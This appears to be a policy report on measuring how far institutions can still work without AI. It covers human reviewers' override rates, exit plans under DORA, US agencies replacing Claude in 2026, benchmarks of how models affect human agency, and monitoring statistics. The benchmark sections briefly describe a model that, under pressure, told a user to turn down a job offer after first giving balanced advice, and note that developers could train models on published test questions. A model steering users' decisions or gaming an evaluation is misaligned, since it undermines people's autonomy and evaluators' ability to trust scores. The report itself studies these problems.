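Many institutions keep people in charge by having them review the AI's recommendations. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the AI is nearly always right or that reviewers approve whatever it recommends.

The test of sending officials some cases that they ought to reject, described at the start, can distinguish the two. It can also give an estimate of how many real errors are getting through:

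number of AI errors ≈ correct overrides ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose an insurer's reviewers check 1,000 recommendations and overturn ten. Senior staff re-examine the ten changes and agree with eight. The insurer has also planted 50 wrong recommendations among the real ones.

| | Careful reviewers | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
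| Estimated real errors by the AI | 9 | 80 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 1 | 72 |

If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the insurer will underestimate how many errors its reviewers miss. It could make the planted errors realistic by reusing the AI's past mistakes. An estimate based on fifty planted errors is also quite uncertain, since a team that catches 45 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

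Reviewers could catch every planted error by rejecting every recommendation, so the insurer also needs to track how many sound recommendations they overturn. It should tell reviewers that it runs tests but not when, and remove the planted cases before they affect a customer. The tests may also keep reviewers in practice, but reviewers who become more careful only because of the tests will look better than those in offices without them.

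### Exit plans and the data that banks must report

An exit plan sets out how an organisation would move a service to another supplier or take it back in-house. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to have one for every information and communications technology (ICT) service that supports a critical or important function. They must also keep a register of their ICT contracts and report major incidents. The law covers AI services as ICT, without singling them out.

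Supervisors have used the registers to find suppliers that much of the financial sector relies on. Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* reports that supervisors collected the registers in April and May 2025. In November they designated 19 suppliers as critical, which places them under direct EU oversight. The 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. A bank that uses an AI model through one of these clouds may depend on both the cloud company and the model's developer, so a list of direct suppliers may not show every dependence.

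Compliance with the rule on exit plans is poor. Schmeisser (2026), in *The First Year of DORA*, reports that German financial companies told the supervisor BaFin that many of their ICT contracts had no exit plan. The article appears on the site of a software company that sells templates for such plans, but the finding comes from BaFin. Companies were less likely to have a plan for services that were easy to replace. A high share of contracts with exit plans could therefore mean that a bank is well prepared or that the services it buys are unusually hard to replace.

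It would be more useful to grade each plan by whether the bank has written it, rehearsed it on paper or carried out part of it. For an AI service, the bank could also count how many models from other suppliers have passed the bank's tests, counting models that would fail together as one.

The most relevant published figures come from the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to take back in-house, so about 78% of the outsourced critical functions (0.82 × 0.95) could not easily be moved or taken back. The data are from the end of 2023 and come from the banks' own registers. They cover all kinds of outsourcing, so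 they do not measure how hard it would be to replace AI in particular.

The first annual report on DORA incidents came out in June 2026. According to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, there were 3,386 major incidents in 2025, 29% of which started with an outside supplier. Companies have to report what each incident cost, which could eventually provide good evidence on the cost of outages. For now, the law firm Pillsbury describes the cost data as particularly problematic, and about 15% of incidents had no final report by the cut-off date.

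Monitoring aimed specifically at AI is less developed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, received 28 responses to a survey of its members in early 2025. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (FSB, 2025) reports that a large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, mostly through occasional, voluntary surveys of companies. Many asked about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical the AI applications were. The FSB has proposed indicators of criticality, concentration and substitutability for authorities to use. It also found that financial companies had apparently made little use of generative AI for critical functions, so there is still time to measure what their staff can do without it.

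### When US agencies had to replace Claude

The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 forced many agencies to change supplier at once. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted them for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A memo of 6 March, reported in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, gave the military 180 days, until 2 September, to remove the products.

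| Agency | What it replaced | Replacement | Speed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Claude in its internal chatbot | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Within two weeks | Chatbot's data 13 months older |
| Treasury | Claude Code, used by about 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini | Within about two weeks | Moved "easily", according to a spokesman |
| Defense Department | Claude in classified systems | Several models, including OpenAI's and xAI's | About 90% after six months | "Substantial", but no figure |

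The State Department's chatbot was designed to work with several models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). A source told FedScoop that the order had proved this approach right (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). It was unclear whether two NASA chatbots had any alternative to Claude. The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude almost immediately and expected no effect on its work, because it was only testing the model.

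The military had a harder time. In a Reuters report carried by WDEZ in March, an official said staff were now doing some searches of large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild them. The head of one contractor estimated certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

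The change went faster than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". The Pentagon still missed its deadline because Claude was part of so many systems, according to an October Korean news report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

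Six months is probably longer than the technical work required. Reuters found that some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Evaluators who use a forced change to estimate reversibility therefore need to separate the time people spent making the change from the time they spent waiting.

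Evidence on quality is mostly opinion. Michael, who was defending a policy he had helped carry out, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had called Claude the best model and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. No agency appears to have published a comparison of the old and new models on the same tasks.

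Most of these agencies switched from one AI model to another, so their experience is weak evidence of whether they could work without AI. The staff who went back to Excel came closest to testing that, but nobody has reported how much slower or less accurate they were. Michael drew a lesson about suppliers, calling it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model".

The episode also showed that official records of AI use can be incomplete. FedScoop checked the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's did not, although 100 of its engineers used Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through another company's security product, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. A drill that switched off the AI would help reveal such hidden uses if it blocked every route to the model.

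Agencies may also want to return to an AI system they stopped using. In August, a district judge ruled that the government's actions against Anthropic were unlawful (Alder, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). A month later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting. By late October, the government was offering federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). An agency that had saved its old prompts and workflows could return much more easily than one that had deleted them.

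### Sudden suspensions and short outages

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government agreed to lift the controls about two and a half weeks later. Few customers can have depended on Fable 5 by the time it was disabled, because Anthropic had launched it only days earlier. The same order a year after launch could have been far more disruptive.

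Short outages are more common, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how much work organisations lost in the AI outages of 2025 and 2026, including the Cloudflare failure mentioned earlier.

An organisation could use its own records to measure the loss from an AI outage. Suppose a claims office normally closes 200 claims a day. The AI fails one Tuesday and staff close only 80, but they close 290 the next day. The outage delayed 120 claims, and the office caught up on 90 of them within a day. An evaluator who looked only at Tuesday would overestimate the lasting effect, while one who looked only at the monthly total might miss the outage.

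### Buying or building a model

A government can protect itself against a supplier's withdrawal by controlling the model itself. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, compare the ways in which governments can obtain a language model:

- Buying access through a supplier's cloud is the fastest way and needs almost no hardware, but the government relies on the supplier to keep the service running.
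- Buying a dedicated copy costs less at high volumes and prevents unexpected changes of version.
- Adapting an open-weight model lets the government keep the adapted copy and is much cheaper than starting from scratch.
- Training a new model gives the most control but can be prohibitively expensive.

Many governments combine these approaches. Singapore has funded SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and Switzerland has built a model called Apertus. France and Germany have partnered with the European companies Mistral AI and SAP to run systems for public administration in European data centres. Some of the paper's authors worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, so they know the practical difficulties but may favour building. They do not recommend building in every case, and they advise governments to diversify their suppliers of software, chips, expertise and energy whichever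 approach they choose.

Owning a model does not preserve an institution's ability to work without one. A Singaporean government agency uses a language model with its own database to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. Lu, Xu and colleagues say this makes the analysis 62.5 times faster. At that rate, eight hours of work with the system would take 500 hours without it. If the system failed, the agency would probably have to examine a sample of cases or stop doing the analysis, even if it owned the model.

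### The public's access to a person

Institutions can also remove options from the people they serve. If an office moves its services to an AI system and closes its counter and phone line, people who cannot use the system lose access to those services, and everyone else loses a fallback for when the system gets their request wrong.

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month, 9,500 through an AI assistant and 500 at a counter. Of those 500 applicants, 200 could have used the assistant but preferred to talk to someone. The other 300 needed help from a person to apply. Closing the counter would shut out 300 people each month, even though the office could truthfully report that 97% of applicants could use the assistant.

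The counter becomes harder to defend as fewer people use it. If it costs $50,000 a month to run and handles 500 applications, each application costs $100. If only 100 people still applied there, each application would cost $500, but the service would matter as much to those 100 people as before. Reporting both the cost per application and the number of people who have no other way to apply would show this tradeoff.

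An evaluator could test whether people can still get help from a human by having trained callers present realistic problems. If 70 of 100 calls reach a person but only 40 reach someone with the authority to correct a decision, the second figure is the better indicator of whether callers have an option. The evaluator should also record how long each call took and whether the caller needed an online account or a smartphone to get through.

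Some of these calls should be made while the AI is switched off. A counter staffed for 500 applications a month could not cope if the other 9,500 applicants came too, so the people who always depend on it could lose access along with everyone else.

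## Running the indicators as a regular monitoring programme

A single fallback drill shows what an office can do without AI this month. To find out whether its options are shrinking, someone has to repeat the drill the same way for years and decide in advance how large a change calls for action. Several organisations already publish regular data on AI, but nearly all of it measures how AI is used rather than what options people have.

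### Who holds the data

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026, and anyone may download and reuse the figures. The dataset excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably underrepresents business use. Anthropic (2026) now samples Claude conversations every day for its Economic Index and releases monthly figures. Each earlier report relied on a single week. Both companies decide when to publish and can change their methods.

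Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Most (68%) said they learned more with AI, and people who delegated whole tasks said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments do not rule out skill erosion. It excluded people with fewer than five recent sessions, so the analysis would miss most people who had stopped using Claude.

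Official surveys cover firms regardless of which AI supplier they use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, each of which reports every 12 weeks for a year. The survey can therefore track the share of firms using AI, but it cannot track whether a particular firm comes to rely on AI more over several years.

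Changing the wording of a survey question can make results from before and after the change hard to compare. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that reported use among manufacturers was 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, higher in the new series than in the old one. Asking some firms the old question for another year would have shown how much of any later rise came from growth in AI use rather than the new wording.

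Allen also compared the Census figure of 18% of firms using AI with a survey of executives, in which 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI. Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the executive survey gives large employers more weight. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census data by employment and gets only 32%. Weighting therefore seems to account for about 14 points of the 60-point gap, so the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents may matter more than Allen suggests.

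Payment records, such as those behind the monthly index from Ramp (2026), show what firms did rather than what they said, but they miss free tools and AI bundled into other software. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reports that a better way of counting purchases of Google's models raised Google's measured adoption rate from between 1% and 2% to about 4%. JPMorganChase counts a small business as an adopter for ever once it has paid for AI, so that number can't show firms giving up AI. The bank also has a separate definition of current users, which can show this.

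Cen and colleagues regularly update their public dataset of supply-chain relationships with automated searches. They checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full; for four of the others, they could not check the source. They search in English and from San Francisco, so they probably miss many deals reported elsewhere. The number of recorded relationships could also rise because journalists are writing more about AI.

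Health registries could come closer to tracking doctors' skill over time, because adenoma detection is already a standard measure of quality. Each record would need to show whether the AI was on and how long the doctor had been using it. Otherwise, gains from using the AI could hide a decline in doctors' ability to detect adenomas without it.

### What only the companies know

Only an AI company can see whether the same person hands over more of a task each month, or how its users behave after an outage. Even Sharma and colleagues rated Claude conversations one at a time. They recommend interviewing users and analysing several sessions together to catch effects that build up.

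A company could publish useful figures without releasing any conversations, such as the share of daily users who take a break of at least a week each quarter. If that share fell from 30% to 12% in two years, people might be finding it harder to stop using the assistant, or the assistant might have become more useful. Researchers could not tell which from the figure alone, but they would know where to run a withdrawal test.

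More detailed ratings of conversations would not solve this problem. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rated who was in control in about 250,000 conversations and found that the human led in 72%. But someone can direct every sentence of an AI-drafted letter and still be unable to write one alone.

### Benchmarks that score the models

Evaluators without access to a company's records can still test its models. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, scored 20 models on six behaviours meant to support human agency:

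- asking clarifying questions
- respecting the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- keeping social boundaries.

One AI model wrote 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour, and another graded the replies by deducting points from 10. In the learning tests, for example, a student asks for guidance but not the answer, and a model that gives the complete solution loses 7 points. Average scores ranged from 12.8% for asking clarifying questions to 41.6% for respecting values.

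Those models are now old. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones in 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, they did worst on learning and skills. The longer format also revealed failures that a single-reply test would have missed, such as a model that gave balanced advice about a job offer and then, under pressure, told the user to turn it down.

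The AI grader is least reliable when judging whether a system encourages learning. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the grader with 468 human raters, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on whether the system left important decisions to the user, but 0.29 on whether it encouraged learning.

Even with perfect grading, these scores would describe how a model behaves, not what people can do, because simulated users cannot lose skills or switch suppliers. A real pupil whose tutor withholds the answer can open another chatbot, while an experienced accountant may lose nothing by getting a direct answer. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that passing an agency test does not show that users become more autonomous. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) instead proposes evaluating over time whether repeated help leaves people more or less able to act on their own.

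Researchers could check whether the benchmarks predict skill loss by randomly giving people a high-scoring or a low-scoring model for six months, then testing everyone without the model. If the two groups did equally well, the score would be a poor guide to skill loss.

### How many cases a skill series needs

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to detect a fall in unaided adenoma detection from 28% to 24%. The number of examinations it needs in each period is

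*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.28 − 0.24)²

= 7.84 × 0.384 ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 1,880

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change that did not happen to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the fall if it is real. The middle term reflects chance variation between patients. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, smaller falls require many more examinations to detect. A fall from 28% to 26% would take about 7,700 in each period.

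The colonoscopy studies described earlier were too small for this purpose. By the same formula, the Polish study had about a 41% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 24%, and the Norwegian study of experienced doctors had about a 56% chance.

Both figures are optimistic, because the formula treats every examination as independent. Some doctors find more adenomas than others, so 50 examinations by one doctor carry less information than 50 by different doctors. To allow for this clustering, the hospitals would multiply the number of cases by

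1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of cases per doctor in each period and ρ measures how alike one doctor's cases are, from 0 to 1. With 50 cases each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The hospitals would then need about 6,500 cases from 130 doctors in each period. Collecting more cases from each doctor helps only up to a point, since at this ρ they would need at least 94 doctors (1,880 × 0.05) however many cases each one did.

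Following the same doctors through both periods reduces the number of cases needed, because stable differences between doctors cancel out. If doctors' underlying detection rates in the two periods have a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier falls to 1.45 (3.45 − 50 × 0.05 × 0.8). About 2,700 cases from 55 doctors would then be enough.

Before any adjustment for clustering, a study with a comparison group needs about 15,000 cases in total, compared with 3,760 for a simple before-and-after study. Subtracting one group's change from the other's combines the random error in both, so each group needs twice as many cases in each period as the simple study would. Few hospitals could collect so many unaided examinations alone, so they would probably have to pool their data.

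### Staggered rollout and baselines

Large organisations often introduce software at a few sites at a time. If they choose the order at random, the sites still waiting provide a comparison group at little extra cost. For example, 12 clinics could all measure unaided detection first, after which a new group of four would start using AI every six months.

| Clinics | Start using AI | Detection at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
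|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | At the start | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Group B | After 6 months | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| Group C | After 12 months | 28% | 27% | 27% |

In the first six months, group A falls by four points and the waiting clinics by one, so the estimated loss from AI is three points. In the next six months, group B falls by three points while group C stays level, so the estimate is again three. Comparing group B with group A instead would give an estimate of only one point, because group A is still losing skill. Evaluators should therefore compare new users only with clinics that have not started using AI.

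The comparison ends when group C gets the AI. A year is too short to detect a loss that builds up over a decade, so it would be useful to hold a few sites back for longer. But if the tool works well, patients at those sites miss its benefits. In an office, staff at the waiting sites may use AI on their own phones, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

The first measurement has to come before anyone uses the AI. If group B had first measured its skills after 12 months, its baseline would have been 24%. If detection had then stayed at 24%, the clinics would have concluded that their skills had not declined.

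National statistics already face the problem of starting measurement after people have adopted AI. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will begin surveying the public's use of AI in January 2027. According to Allen, about 41% of the US workforce already used generative AI at work by November 2025. Organisations that took no measurements before adoption can look for old test results or records from that period, though these rarely match a new test exactly.

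### Why a single index misleads

Combining all the indicators into one number can hide changes in them. Suppose a country tracks supplier concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), and dependence with the share of workers who fail a withdrawal test. In two years the HHI falls 30%, from 3,000 to 2,100, while the share who fail rises 30%, from 20% to 26%. If both indicators are set to 100 at the start, with higher numbers meaning fewer options, concentration is now 70 and dependence is 130, so their average is still 100.

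| Weight on dependence | Combined index | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88 | Options have grown |
| 50% | 100 | Nothing has changed |
| 70% | 112 | Options have shrunk |

The result depends on the weights, and no fact about the country can show which weights are right. Equal weights do not avoid the problem, because the result also depends on how the evaluator expresses each indicator. The evaluator could express the same data as the effective number of suppliers, which rises from 3.3 to 4.8, and the share of workers who pass, which falls from 80% to 74%. An equally weighted index of those two figures would show options growing by 18%.

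The gain and the loss also affect different people. A wider choice of suppliers helps the firms that buy AI, but it doesn't help a worker who can no longer do the job without AI.

Averaging the scores on the benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues hides a similar conflict. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on respecting users' unusual values, at 23%, compared with 56% for Meta's. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish separate scores for each area and do not name a best model.

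### Alarm levels

The alternative is to publish each series separately, with a stated level at which someone has to act. Setting that level at the size of loss that matters works badly. If a fall of four points matters and the threshold is also four, about half of true four-point falls will, by chance, measure less than four and not trigger action.

The table shows what would happen in 100 hospital departments if five had a true fall of four points and the rest had not changed. It assumes each department has 1,880 independent cases in each period.

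| Alarm sounds at an observed fall of | True falls caught, out of 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 points | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 2.8 points | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 1.8 points | 4.7 | 9.9 |

Lowering the level from 2.8 to 1.8 points catches 0.7 more true falls but adds about 7.5 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a true fall is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary retest and may teach staff to ignore the next alarm, while a missed fall means undetected adenomas and a longer period of retraining.

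A cheap second test makes this tradeoff easier. Departments that trigger the lower alarm could first test their doctors on recorded examinations. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, requiring both tests to show a fall would catch 88% of true falls and give false alarms in 1% of unchanged departments.

Alarms that compare each quarter with the one before can miss a slow decline. Suppose a department has 1,880 cases every quarter and its detection rate falls by one percentage point a quarter. An alarm set to go off at a 1.8-point drop would have only about a 30% chance of going off at each comparison, although the rate would be four points lower after a year. Evaluators should therefore also compare every result with the original baseline, which would catch the four-point fall about 94% of the time.

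For some indicators, the right alarm level depends on what people need rather than on chance variation. The insurer described earlier needs 13 experienced people to handle 250 urgent claims a week by hand. Recruiting and training replacements takes about ten weeks, so an alarm triggered only when the number fell below 13 would come too late.

### When an indicator becomes a target

Once a bonus or a contract depends on an indicator, people have a reason to improve the number by any means. Suppose 14 of a manager's 20 staff (70%) pass an unaided test. If the manager finds reasons to excuse four who would have failed, the rate rises to 88% (14 of 16) without anyone's skills improving. A supplier judged on whether customers can export their data could pass by offering a file that no competitor's system can read.

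Benchmarks are easy to game. Sturgeon and colleagues have published their test questions, so a developer could train a model on them. A model that asked a clarifying question before every answer would also score well, but it would annoy users whose requests were already clear. Even without gaming, scores may not carry over to real products. Sturgeon and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that asked the most clarifying questions, scored 67%, but that its score dropped with almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit.

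User approval would be a particularly bad target, since users tended to like the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged.

Evaluators can make the test harder to game by choosing dates at random, keeping some of the questions secret and counting absent staff as failures until they take it. They can also compare the pass rate with a measure that is harder to fake, such as how much work the office handles in surprise drills. If the pass rate rises from 70% to 88% but the office handles no more work in the drills, evaluators should check who took the test.

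Penalties make the problem worse, since a manager who would lose a bonus over a bad result has good reason to hide it. A regulator could respond to a first alarm with retraining and reserve fines for organisations that falsify their results or ignore repeated alarms.
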